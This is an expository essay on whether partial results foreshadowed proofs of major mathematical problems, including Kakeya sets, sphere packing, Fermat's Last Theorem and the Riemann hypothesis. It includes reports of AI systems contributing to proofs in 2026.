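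Thirteen years later, the full proof has still not appeared in print. Helfgott's *Publications* page lists a book, forthcoming in the Annals of Mathematics Studies, that is meant to replace three preprints. A first version passed review in 2015 with major revisions optional, but Helfgott chose to rewrite it and asked for another round of review. There also seems to be no finished formal proof. When Carneiro (2020) asked in *Formalizing the ternary Goldbach conjecture* what a formal proof would require, Kevin Buzzard doubted that anyone could formalise the brute-force computation.

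A second proof now avoids most of this. By 1997, Dmitrii Zinoviev had lowered the threshold to $10^{20}$ assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a computer check covered everything below it. The hypothesis is now a theorem for Dirichlet L-functions, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the Lean checks without finding an error. That should make the 1997 proof unconditional.

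### Kakeya sets in three dimensions

The thresholds for weak Goldbach fell steadily for decades. For the Kakeya conjecture, the best bound barely improved between 1995 and 2025, then reached the conjectured value in one step.

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. A ball is an obvious example, but around 1920 Abram Besicovitch found Kakeya sets in the plane with arbitrarily small area. The conjecture is that such sets nevertheless have full dimension. If thickening a set in space by a small distance $\delta$ gives it a volume of about $\delta^{3-d}$, its dimension is $d$, so the conjecture is that $d=3$ even when the set itself has no volume. (There are several definitions of dimension, and the differences matter in some of the results below.)

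To study this, mathematicians replace the segments with tubes of thickness $\delta$. There are about $\delta^{-2}$ distinguishable directions, and each tube has volume about $\delta^2$, so the volumes of the tubes add up to about 1. If a typical point of the set lies in $\mu$ tubes, the set they cover has volume about $1/\mu$. The conjecture is then that $\mu$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of $1/\delta$.

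Thomas Wolff proved in 1995 that $\mu$ is at most about $\delta^{-1/2}$, which makes the dimension at least 5/2. He took one tube and cut it into $1/\delta$ pieces of length $\delta$. About $\mu$ other tubes pass through each piece, so about $\mu/\delta$ tubes cross the chosen one, sticking out of it like the bristles of a hairbrush. The bristles overlap little because they lie in planes through the chosen tube and the conjecture is known to hold in two dimensions. The hairbrush therefore has volume about $(\mu/\delta)\cdot\delta^2=\mu\delta$. This can't exceed the total volume $1/\mu$, so $\mu^2\le1/\delta$. If the tubes are a millionth of a unit thick, there are about $10^{12}$ of them, and at most about 1,000 can pass through a typical point.

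Wolff's argument works equally well with complex numbers in place of real ones, and there 5/2 is the true answer. Nets Katz, Izabella Łaba and Terence Tao found an example called the Heisenberg group, one version of which is the surface

$$|z_1|^2+|z_2|^2-|z_3|^2=1$$

in three complex coordinates. It contains a great many complex lines, and the corresponding tubes overlap exactly as much as Wolff's bound permits. The surface has five real dimensions, which count as 5/2 complex ones. Zahl (2025), in *A Survey of the Kakeya conjecture, 2000-2025*, calls such an example a near miss and treats it as a barrier to any proof that would also apply to it.

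In 2000 Katz, Łaba and Tao raised the bound to 5/2 plus a tiny constant. They assumed that some Kakeya set had dimension exactly 5/2 and worked out what it would look like. It would have to resemble the Heisenberg group in at least two ways:

- It would be sticky, which means that the thin tubes bunch together inside thicker tubes as much as their different directions permit, at every scale.
- It would be grainy, which means that within a small ball the set consists of thin parallel slabs.

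They then found a contradiction by cutting the set with three equally spaced parallel planes. A tube that passes through a point $a$ of the first plane and a point $b$ of the last one meets the middle plane at $(a+b)/2$, and its direction depends on $b-a$. A small Kakeya set has few midpoints, and so few sums $a+b$. A theorem from additive combinatorics then implies that there are few differences $b-a$, and so few directions, but a Kakeya set has a tube in every direction. This argument alone gives a lower bound on the dimension only slightly above 2, but combining it with the structure of the hypothetical set gives slightly more than 5/2. The argument doesn't rule out the Heisenberg group, because its lines don't point in every direction.

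The gain covers almost none of the distance from 5/2 to 3. The important part was the description of a set that would only just violate the conjecture, because it turned out to fit every possible counterexample, not just one of dimension 5/2.

Guth (2026), in *The Kakeya conjecture in R3*, explains how this works. Let $\beta$ be the smallest exponent for which every sticky set $T$ of $|T|$ tubes has $\mu(T)\le|T|^\beta$, ignoring small factors. Wolff's theorem says that $\beta\le1/4$, and the conjecture for sticky sets is that $\beta=0$. Suppose that $\beta$ is positive, and take a worst case, a sticky set with $\mu(T)\approx|T|^\beta$. Thicken its tubes to some larger width, and write $T'$ for the set of thick tubes and $T''$ for the thin tubes inside one of them. A point lies in at most $\mu(T')$ thick tubes and, within each, in at most $\mu(T'')$ thin ones. Both collections are sticky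 as well, so

$$|T|^\beta\approx\mu(T)\;\le\;\mu(T')\,\mu(T'')\;\le\;|T'|^\beta\,|T''|^\beta\approx|T|^\beta.$$

The two ends are equal, so everything in between must be equal too. In particular, wherever several thick tubes cross, the thin tubes inside each thick tube must fill almost exactly the same small part of the crossing.

The slabs follow from this very demanding condition. If the thick tubes have width $\sqrt\delta$, then in a ball of that size the thin tubes from one thick tube are practically parallel, so the set looks like a bundle of straight strands. The same set is also a bundle of strands in the direction of another thick tube, so it is made of flat slabs.

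The slabs tilt as one moves along a tube. In the Heisenberg group, with suitable coordinates, the slope at the point $z$ is the complex conjugate $\bar z$, and the slabs keep fitting together because $z\bar z$ is always a real number. Katz and Tao planned to show that in a worst case the slopes would have to follow something like complex conjugation. The real numbers have no such operation, so this would rule out a worst case. Tao first made the plan public in a 2014 blog post, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl carried it out in 2022, which proved the conjecture for sticky sets in three dimensions.

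The final proof therefore kept the structure that the tiny gain had revealed, but ruled it out differently. In 2000 the contradiction came from requiring the tubes to point in every direction. Wang and Zahl's theorem assumes only the weaker condition that the tubes don't cluster too much in any convex region, and the contradiction comes from the difference between real and complex numbers.

Wang and Zahl still had to deal with sets that aren't sticky, and they had no plan to follow. According to Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), they started from Larry Guth's 2014 theorem that every counterexample must be grainy. They showed that any bound below 3 could be improved a little. These improvements can't stop below 3, because the argument would also apply to the value where they stopped. They published the result in *Volume estimates for unions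 of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture* (2025).

In 2019, Katz and Zahl extended the bound of Katz, Łaba and Tao from one of the weaker definitions of dimension to the Hausdorff dimension, for which there is a second near miss. They showed that every counterexample to their bound would resemble one of the two near misses, and ruled out each type separately. Their bound was again 5/2 plus a tiny constant, but Zahl writes that the ideas behind it had no substantial role in the final proof. In 2019 it would have been hard to tell from the two theorems that the earlier one would matter more.

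In four dimensions, the bounds had little time to improve after 2025 before a proof appeared. *New bound on the Hausdorff dimension of Kakeya sets in $\mathbb{R}^4$* (Rai Choudhuri, 2026) used the three-dimensional theorem to obtain a lower bound of 3.073 in October. That month, OpenAI released a 175-page proof that the dimension is 4. The proof relies on an estimate from the three-dimensional work, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). In November, *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (2026) reported that another OpenAI manuscript had settled every dimension by proving local smoothing, a stronger conjecture about waves.

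### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest share of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In $n$ dimensions, a point is a list of $n$ coordinates, and a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of its centre. Before 2016, mathematicians knew the answer only in one, two and three dimensions.

In eight dimensions, the best known packing puts the centres of the balls at the points of the $E_8$ lattice. The coordinates of each centre are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and they add up to an even number. Neighbouring centres are $\sqrt2$ apart, and the balls fill $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25.4%. In 24 dimensions, the best known packing uses the Leech lattice and fills about 0.19%.

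These packings are lower bounds on the best density. For an upper bound, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to turn a suitable function into a proof. Take a smooth function $f$ on $n$-dimensional space that decays quickly, and let $\hat f$ be its Fourier transform, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Suppose that $f(x)\le0$ whenever $x$ is at distance $r$ or more from the origin, that $\hat f$ is never negative, and that $f(0)$ and $\hat f(0)$ are positive. Then no packing has a density above

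$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}\cdot\text{volume of a ball of radius } r/2.$$

The proof is short if the centres form a lattice $\Lambda$. Scale it so that its nearest points are $r$ apart, and let $V$ be the volume of space per point. The Poisson summation formula relates the values of $f$ on $\Lambda$ to those of $\hat f$ on a second lattice $\Lambda^*$, called the dual:

$$\sum_{x\in\Lambda}f(x)=\frac1V\sum_{y\in\Lambda^*}\hat f(y).$$

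Every term on the left except $f(0)$ is zero or negative, so the sum is at most $f(0)$. The terms on the right are all nonnegative, so that sum is at least $\hat f(0)/V$. Therefore $1/V\le f(0)/\hat f(0)$, and multiplying by the volume of a ball gives the bound.

Each suitable function $f$ proves an upper bound on packing density, and a better $f$ proves a smaller one. Cohn and Elkies used functions with finitely many coefficients to adjust. In dimensions 8 and 24, their bounds were only slightly above the densities of $E_8$ and the Leech lattice. This suggested that in each of these dimensions some $f$ would give a bound exactly equal to the density. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (de Laat and Vallentin, 2016) calls such a function "magic".

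The proof of the bound also shows what a magic function must look like. Equality holds only if every term the proof discards is zero. For $E_8$, which is its own dual, both $f$ and $\hat f$ must therefore vanish at every distance between two lattice points, namely $\sqrt2,\sqrt4,\sqrt6$ and so on. Both must touch zero there without changing sign, except for $f$ at $\sqrt2$.

A polynomial multiplied by a bell curve has only finitely many zeros, so it can't meet this condition. More computing with such functions would have brought the bound ever closer to the density of $E_8$, but never down to it. These bounds were good evidence that a proof existed, but improving them this way could not have produced it.

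Viazovska (2016), in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8*, found the function. It combines pieces of the form

$$\sin^2\!\Bigl(\frac{\pi|x|^2}{2}\Bigr)\int_0^\infty\varphi(t)\,e^{-\pi|x|^2t}\,dt,$$

where the formula applies directly to large $|x|$ and extends to small $|x|$. The first factor touches zero wherever $|x|^2$ is an even number, which takes care of $f$. The difficulty is to make $\hat f$ vanish in the same places. Taking the Fourier transform of a bell curve in effect replaces $t$ by $1/t$, so $\varphi$ needs exact symmetries that are compatible with this. Viazovska built it from modular forms, functions from number theory with symmetries of just this kind.

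Cohn (2016), in *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, considers Viazovska's eight-dimensional proof remarkably simple for a subject full of complicated proofs. Cohn and three others soon joined Viazovska to adapt the method to 24 dimensions. Both theorems now have Lean proofs. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports that the AI system Gauss built on people's earlier work to complete the eight-dimensional case in five days, and took two weeks to complete the 24-dimensional case, which has over 200,000 lines of code.

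### What could people have known beforehand?

Sphere packing probably gave the clearest advance sign that better numbers would lead to a proof. The density of $E_8$, which comes from a lattice, closely matched an upper bound from Fourier analysis, and two such different calculations were unlikely to agree so closely by accident. The best bound the method could give therefore appeared to equal the bound needed for a full proof. For union-closed sets, by contrast, one could work out that Gilmer's argument could reach only 0.382, short of the conjectured 0.5.

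The agreement is also rare, which makes it more informative. Cohn and Elkies computed bounds for dimensions up to 36, and in most of them the bound is clearly above the best known packing. In those dimensions a better function would still improve the bound, but there is no reason to expect it to lead to a proof. *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) describes even the four-dimensional problem as far out of reach. However, the agreement did not show how to find the function needed for a proof, and Viazovska found it more than a decade later.

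Once weak Goldbach had been proved above an explicit threshold, only finitely many cases remained, so lowering the threshold far enough would let computers finish the proof. There was no known obstacle to doing this with the same method, whereas for sums of two primes the same calculation showed where the method would fail. The 1997 conditional proof also showed that computers could handle the remaining cases if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was widely believed, was true.

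The timing was harder to foresee, although a crude extrapolation would have come surprisingly close. Between 1989 and 2002 the number of digits in the threshold fell by a factor of about 32. At that rate, the threshold would have reached the range of Helfgott and Platt's check around 2016, three years after it actually did. The close match may well be luck, since Helfgott got there by replacing much of the earlier work.

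The Kakeya problem had a known barrier, so a rule that progress stops at barriers would have given the wrong forecast. But here, unlike with the parity barrier, mathematicians could say how the near miss differed from a real Kakeya set, and they had theorems that used the difference. In 2000 they used the directions of the tubes, and later they used the fact that the real numbers have nothing like complex conjugation. Nobody has a comparable theorem for twin primes.

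Even so, the evidence before 2025 was mixed. Katz and Tao's plan applied only to sticky sets, and nobody had shown that a worst case must be sticky. Showing this is the first logical step in the finished proof, although mathematicians understood it last.

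## When did the proof come by another route?

By 1993, computers had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to 4,000,000. In June of that year, Andrew Wiles announced a proof for all exponents that used none of those checks. At least five numbers measured progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, and so far there is no sign that any of them helped with the proof of November 2026.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

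The theorem is that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Proving it for $n=4$ and for odd primes is enough, because a solution for an exponent such as 15 also gives a solution for exponent 3, using $x^5$, $y^5$ and $z^5$. Fermat dealt with 4 and Leonhard Euler with 3, and by 1839 others had added 5 and 7, each with a separate argument.

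In 1847 Ernst Kummer found an argument that covers many primes at once. Let $\zeta$ be a complex number other than 1 with $\zeta^p=1$. Then

$$x^p+y^p=(x+y)(x+\zeta y)(x+\zeta^2y)\cdots(x+\zeta^{p-1}y).$$

Suppose this product equals $z^p$ and the factors on the right have nothing in common. Then each factor should be a $p$th power, more or less, just as two whole numbers without a common factor must both be squares if their product is a square. This leads to a contradiction. But showing that each factor is a $p$th power this way requires numbers built from $\zeta$ to split into primes in only one way, which is false for every prime $p$ from 23 on. Unique factorization also fails for numbers built from $\sqrt{-5}$, where 6 is both $2\cdot3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of these four factors splits further.

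Kummer repaired this by adding "ideal numbers", extra factors that split both factorisations into the same pieces. Each factor of $x^p+y^p$ is then the $p$th power of an ideal number, though not necessarily of an ordinary one. The ideal numbers fall into finitely many classes, and the ordinary numbers make up one of them. If $p$ doesn't divide the number of classes, an ideal number whose $p$th power is ordinary must itself be ordinary, and the original argument works. Kummer called such primes regular. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67.

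About 61% of primes seem to be regular, but when Wiles announced his proof, nobody had even shown that there are infinitely many. For the irregular primes, Kummer and later Harry Vandiver devised further tests that were well suited to computers. Computers had checked exponents up to 125,000 in the 1970s and up to 4,000,000 in 1993.

Gerd Faltings took a different approach in 1983. Dividing Fermat's equation by $z^n$ turns a solution into a point with rational coordinates on the curve $u^n+v^n=1$. Faltings proved that a large class of curves, including these for $n\ge4$, have only finitely many such points. Fermat's equation therefore has only finitely many solutions with no common factor for each exponent from 4 up.

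In 1985, Andrew Granville and Roger Heath-Brown independently deduced that the theorem is true for almost all exponents. A solution for exponent $5m$ is also a solution for exponent 5, made up of $m$th powers. Exponent 5 has only finitely many solutions, so this can happen for only finitely many $m$, and the theorem holds for all but finitely many multiples of 5. The same argument works for multiples of 7, 11 and every larger prime. Nearly every whole number is a multiple of at least one of these primes, so the exceptions are a vanishing share of all exponents.

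By this measure the theorem was 100% proved in 1985. But the result settled no new prime exponents, which were the cases that mattered. This was possible because the primes are also a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

Wiles's proof starts from a suggestion by Gerhard Frey. If $a^p+b^p=c^p$ had a solution, one could write down the curve

$$y^2=x(x-a^p)(x+b^p),$$

which is an example of an elliptic curve. Many mathematicians believed that every elliptic curve is modular. This means that the number of solutions of its equation modulo each prime matches a coefficient of a modular form, one of the highly symmetric functions that Viazovska later used for sphere packing. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not be modular, because it would lead to a modular form of a type that doesn't exist. Wiles, with Richard Taylor's help in repairing a gap, then proved that all elliptic curves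 in a class that includes Frey's are modular. A solution would therefore give a curve that is both modular and not modular, so there is none.

This argument covers primes from 5 up, so the old proofs for 3 and 4 are still needed. It doesn't need the computations or Kummer's theorem about regular primes, but Kummer's method lasted. Richard Dedekind developed ideal numbers into ideals, which are now basic to algebra. The study of Kummer's classes grew into Iwasawa theory, in which Wiles had proved a major theorem before turning to Fermat. A key step in the proof compares the sizes of two algebraic objects, one of which generalises Kummer's group of classes.

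### Five measures of the Riemann hypothesis

For real numbers $s>1$, the zeta function is

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^\infty\frac1{n^s}=\prod_p\frac1{1-p^{-s}},$$

where the product has one factor for each prime $p$. There is only one natural way to extend it to complex numbers, and it works everywhere except at $s=1$. The extended function is zero at $-2,-4,-6$ and so on, which people call the trivial zeros. All the other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The critical line consists of the numbers with real part exactly 1/2, and the hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero lies on it.

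According to the Clay Mathematics Institute, the hypothesis concerns how far the primes deviate from their average distribution. Each zero adds a wave to the count of primes up to $x$, and the height of a wave from a zero with real part $\beta$ grows roughly like $x^\beta$. A single zero with real part 0.9 would repeatedly produce errors of around $x^{0.9}$, even if all the others except its mirror images were on the line with real part 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about this line, so any zero to its left has a partner to its right. Ruling out zeros with real part above 1/2 is therefore enough to prove the hypothesis.

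The best-known measure is the proportion of zeros on the line. Write $T$ for a height, meaning a limit on the imaginary part of the zeros. The number of zeros up to height $T$ is about $\frac{T}{2\pi}\log T$. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, recounts how the proportion rose:

- G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood later found at least a constant times $T$ of them, which is still a vanishing share.
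- Atle Selberg obtained a positive share in 1942.
- Norman Levinson passed 1/3 in 1974, and Brian Conrey passed 2/5 in 1989.
- Further work brought the share to 0.4173, just above 5/12.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised the bound to 67.25%. In the 1970s Hugh Montgomery and a colleague, Taylor, had shown that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple, meaning that no two of them coincide. Roughly speaking, their method limits how often zeros share the same height. A zero off the line has a mirror image at its own height, so the pair looks much like a double zero. With an unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem, the same limit can therefore apply to zeros off the line. Lamzouri's shorter proof does this with a single inequality.

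The method behind the jump has its own limit, about 0.68185 according to 冷眸's *Claude挑战黎曼猜想失败，却刷新了沉寂数十年的数学下界* (2026). Anthropic also said in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

Even a proportion of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, for the same reason as with Fermat's exponents. It would mean that the share of zeros off the line tends to zero as $T$ grows. There are about four trillion zeros up to height $10^{12}$, so a million exceptions would be one in four million. If the number of exceptions kept growing like $\sqrt T$, their share would still tend to zero, even though the hypothesis would be false.

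The second measure is the number of zeros that people have checked. On the critical line, a suitably rotated version of the zeta function takes only real values, so each change of sign reveals a zero on the line. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to a given height. If the two counts agree, every zero up to that height is on the line. By 2021, David Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked the zeros up to height $3\times10^{12}$ this way, about 12 trillion in all.

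A density bound limits how many zeros can be far from the line. For several decades, the best general bound on the number with real part at least $\sigma$ up to height $T$ was $T^{\frac{12}{5}(1-\sigma)}$, ignoring smaller factors. Larry Guth and James Maynard lowered the coefficient 12/5 to 30/13 in 2024. For $\sigma=3/4$ and $T=10^{12}$, this reduces the bound from about 16 million zeros to about 8 million. The coefficient can't go below 2, because the number of zeros with real part at least 1/2 is about $T$. Even a coefficient of 2 would allow around $\sqrt T$ zeros with real part 3/4 or more.

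These bounds can still partly replace the Riemann hypothesis in proofs about primes. Guth and Maynard used them to show that intervals of length about $x^{17/30}$ near $x$ contain the expected number of primes. The previous exponent was 7/12, and the Riemann hypothesis would give about 1/2.

The de Bruijn–Newman constant comes from placing the zeta function in a family of functions indexed by a number $t$, which acts like time in the spreading of heat. As $t$ increases, zeros off the line move toward it, and once they are all on the line they stay there. The constant is the earliest $t$ at which they are all on the line. The zeta function corresponds to $t=0$, so the hypothesis is true exactly when the constant is at most 0. Nicolaas de Bruijn proved in 1950 that the constant is at most 1/2, and Brad Rodgers and Tao proved in 2018 that it is at least 0, so the hypothesis is true only if the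 constant is exactly 0. The upper bound was down to 0.2 by 2021, but each reduction relied on checking zeros to a greater height, so no finite amount of checking could bring it to 0.

The last measure is the width of a strip without zeros. Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that there are no zeros close to the line with real part 1, but the width of the region they could exclude shrank toward zero with height. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that some strip of fixed width contains no zeros. OpenAI announced a proof on 6 October 2026. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, traces the first such strip to work on another conjecture, Emil Artin's, where its width was $10^{-6}$. Within a week, Thorner had widened it to 1/6000 for a larger family of functions, with proofs that the system AxiomProver generated.

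| Measure | Best result before the proof | Would the best possible value prove the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros on the line | 67.25% | No, 100% leaves room for exceptions |
| Zeros checked | about 12 trillion | No, there are infinitely many |
| Factor in the density bound | 30/13 | No, even 2 leaves room for exceptions |
| de Bruijn–Newman constant | at most 0.2 | Yes, at 0 |
| Largest possible real part of a zero | at most $1-1/6000$ | Yes, at 1/2 |

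These results would have scored badly if measured by the share of the gap closed. The strip of width 1/6000 covers about 0.03% of the distance from 1 to 1/2, and the first strip covers 0.0002%. But any fixed strip is a new kind of guarantee, like Zhang's first finite bound on prime gaps. Maksym Radziwiłł is quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) as saying that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH."

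People also couldn't tell from the size of the advance how much time was left before a proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao called the October result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that a team of humans and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. The proof came 45 days after OpenAI's announcement.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on

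Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude. The Lean version had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, with about 76,000 lines, which also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. People are still working out how the argument works.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's method of 1969. Stepanov studied an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over a finite field, a number system with only $q$ elements. In this analogue, the number of points on such a curve differs from $q$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt q$. Stepanov constructed a function that has a zero of high multiplicity $m$ at every point of the curve, as $(x-1)^m$ does at $x=1$. A function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity,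 so the curve has at most $D/m$ points. When $m$ is about $\sqrt q$, one can make $D/m$ small enough to give the bound.

Multiplicity involves derivatives, and it isn't clear what the derivative of a whole number should be. The new proof imitates it with theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the proof chains together about $\sqrt X$ theta lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea.

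*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* sets out what follows. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the main estimate in terms of sums such as

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\Bigl(\frac yn-1\Bigr)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)y,$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The theta lifts show that certain positive combinations of such sums stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than $\sqrt y$, over long stretches of arbitrarily large $y$. A zero with real part $\beta>1/2$ would add a wave of height about $y^\beta$, which would break through the ceiling somewhere in a late enough stretch. There is therefore no such zero, and the symmetry about the critical line excludes the zeros on the left.

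Proving the ceiling is the hard part. The proof uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations, and bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, the subject that grew out of Kummer's classes. Tao's initial impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The Langlands program is a network of conjectures that link Galois representations to functions like modular forms, and Wiles's theorem is one case of it.

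None of the published outlines uses the proportion of zeros on the line, the checked zeros, a density bound or the de Bruijn–Newman constant. Alpöge knew the work on the proportion well because he had helped verify the 67.25% result in August, but there is no sign that the proof draws on it. The checked zeros would be of little use anyway, since the argument concerns arbitrarily large $y$.

OpenAI's October release played a part. Besides the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, it contained an argument against Siegel zeros, the hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that Heath-Brown had linked to twin primes. Alpöge recognised this argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and set out to restore it. A list of records would have omitted the argument because its conclusion was weaker than another result in the same release, presumably the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Such a list would also have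 omitted Stepanov's own theorem, because André Weil had already proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves in the 1940s.

This account could still change, because nobody has yet explained the whole proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. Holtz uses a quadratic large sieve, and large sieves are also common in work on density bounds, so the two lines of research may share some technique. On the present record, though, the proof used none of the five numbers.

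On the day of the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This human proof is separate from Alpöge's and doesn't explain it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Vakil as saying that the draft involved no AI and that Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. An earlier attempt by Masullo had failed, and many number theorists withheld judgement. Within hours, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Vakil said that readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Masullo's proof is unconfirmed for now, and the theorem is established by the Lean proof.

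### Primitive sets

In the next case, the proof shares one principle with the partial results but doesn't extend them. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another, such as the primes. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of $1/(a\log a)$ over the members $a$ of any primitive set never exceeds a fixed constant. Problem 1196 on the Erdős Problems website is a conjecture from the 1960s that if every member of the set is at least $x$, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that tends to 0 as $x$ grows. The 1 can't be replaced by a smaller constant, because the numbers with exactly $k$ prime factors give sums that approach 1 as $k$ increases.

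Jared Duker Lichtman's partial result builds on Erdős's argument. Write the prime factors of each number in increasing order, so that 60 becomes 2, 2, 3, 5. For each $a$ in the set, let $L_a$ contain all the numbers whose list begins with the list of $a$. If some number were in both $L_a$ and $L_b$, one of the two lists would be the beginning of the other, so one of $a$ and $b$ would divide the other. In a primitive set, the $L_a$ therefore don't overlap, and their shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1. If $P$ is the largest prime factor of $a$, the share of $L_a$ is

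$$\frac1a\prod_{p<P}\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr)\approx\frac{e^{-\gamma}}{a\log P}.$$

Since $P$ is at most $a$, the sum of $1/(a\log a)$ is at most about $e^\gamma\approx1.781$. In 2022, Lichtman accounted for how much smaller $P$ is than $a$ and lowered this bound to $e^\gamma\pi/4\approx1.399$, about halfway from 1.781 to 1.

In April 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Liam Price, proved the full statement. The proof uses a random process instead of refining Lichtman's estimates. In the simplest form of the proof, each step divides the current number $n$ by a prime power $q$ that divides it, chosen with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$. For example, 12 is divided by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each, and by 3 with probability 0.44. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of $\Lambda(q)$ over all such $q$ add up to $\log n$.

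Suppose a run that starts far out passes through each large number $m$ with probability about $1/(m\log m)$. To reach $n$, it has to come from some multiple $nq$, which happens with total probability

$$\sum_q\frac1{nq\log(nq)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\;\approx\;\frac1n\int_1^\infty\frac{dt}{t\,(\log nt)^2}=\frac1{n\log n}.$$

The pattern therefore carries over from larger numbers to smaller ones, with controllable errors. The same kind of calculation gives a probability close to 1 that the run eventually drops below $x$, as it must, so the scale is also right. Every number in a run divides the ones before it, so a run contains at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities $1/(a\log a)$ of meeting each member $a$ therefore add up to at most about 1, which is the conjecture.

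Lichtman's method also fits this description. If one removes the prime factors of a random whole number from the largest down, the share of $L_a$ is the probability of passing through $a$. Both arguments therefore rely on the fact that a chain of divisors meets a primitive set at most once. But the proof came from removing the factors in a different order, whereas anyone trying to lower 1.399 would naturally have looked for better estimates of the $L_a$.

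## What were partial results worth when the conjecture was false?

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit of 2 or more, the whole numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. These are the even and odd sets of Selberg's example. By the 1950s computers had verified the conjecture for limits well into the hundreds of thousands, but it is false. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

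### Two long checks that misled

Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that counterexamples to Pólya's conjecture exist, without finding one. Sherman Lehman found one in 1960, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest in 1980. For most of the next 340,000 or so integers, more of the numbers up to that point have an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) than an odd number, but the lead never exceeds 829 in that stretch.

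The early evidence looked good because the odd set leads by about $0.685\sqrt x$ on average, which is around 20,600 when $x$ is near 906 million. The zeros of the zeta function add waves to this lead, and the waves rarely line up well enough to cancel it.

Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 has a similar history, except that nobody knows a counterexample. Among the positive integers up to $x$ that aren't divisible by any square above 1, let $M(x)$ be how many have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. The conjecture is that $|M(x)|<\sqrt x$ for every $x$ above 1. Computers have confirmed this for every $x$ up to $10^{16}$, and the ratio $|M(x)|/\sqrt x$ stays below 0.6 from $x=200$ to that limit. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele nevertheless disproved the conjecture in 1985.

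To see how both can be true, write the zeros on the critical line as $\rho=\tfrac12+i\gamma$. If no two of them coincide, then roughly

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt x}\approx\sum_{\gamma>0}\frac{2}{|\rho\,\zeta'(\rho)|}\cos(\gamma\log x-\phi_\rho),$$

where $\zeta'(\rho)$ is the slope of the zeta function at the zero and $\phi_\rho$ is a fixed angle. The largest wave has height 0.18 and the next 0.08, so the ratio can pass 1 only when dozens of waves peak together. The waves run in $\log x$, which is just 37 at $x=10^{16}$. The first wave has gone up and down about 83 times by then, which leaves few chances for dozens of them to agree.

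Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places. They then used a new algorithm for finding near-coincidences among many numbers to choose a value of $\log x$ at which about 70 of the waves nearly peak together. This proved that $M(x)$ exceeds $1.06\sqrt x$ somewhere, though the best known upper bound on the first counterexample is still about $e^{1.96\times10^{19}}$. Steven Gonek has conjectured that the largest values of $|M(x)|/\sqrt x$ grow like $(\log\log\log x)^{5/4}$. This expression rises by only about 40% between $10^{16}$ and $10^{100}$, so even a far longer computation would probably have seemed to support the conjecture just as strongly.

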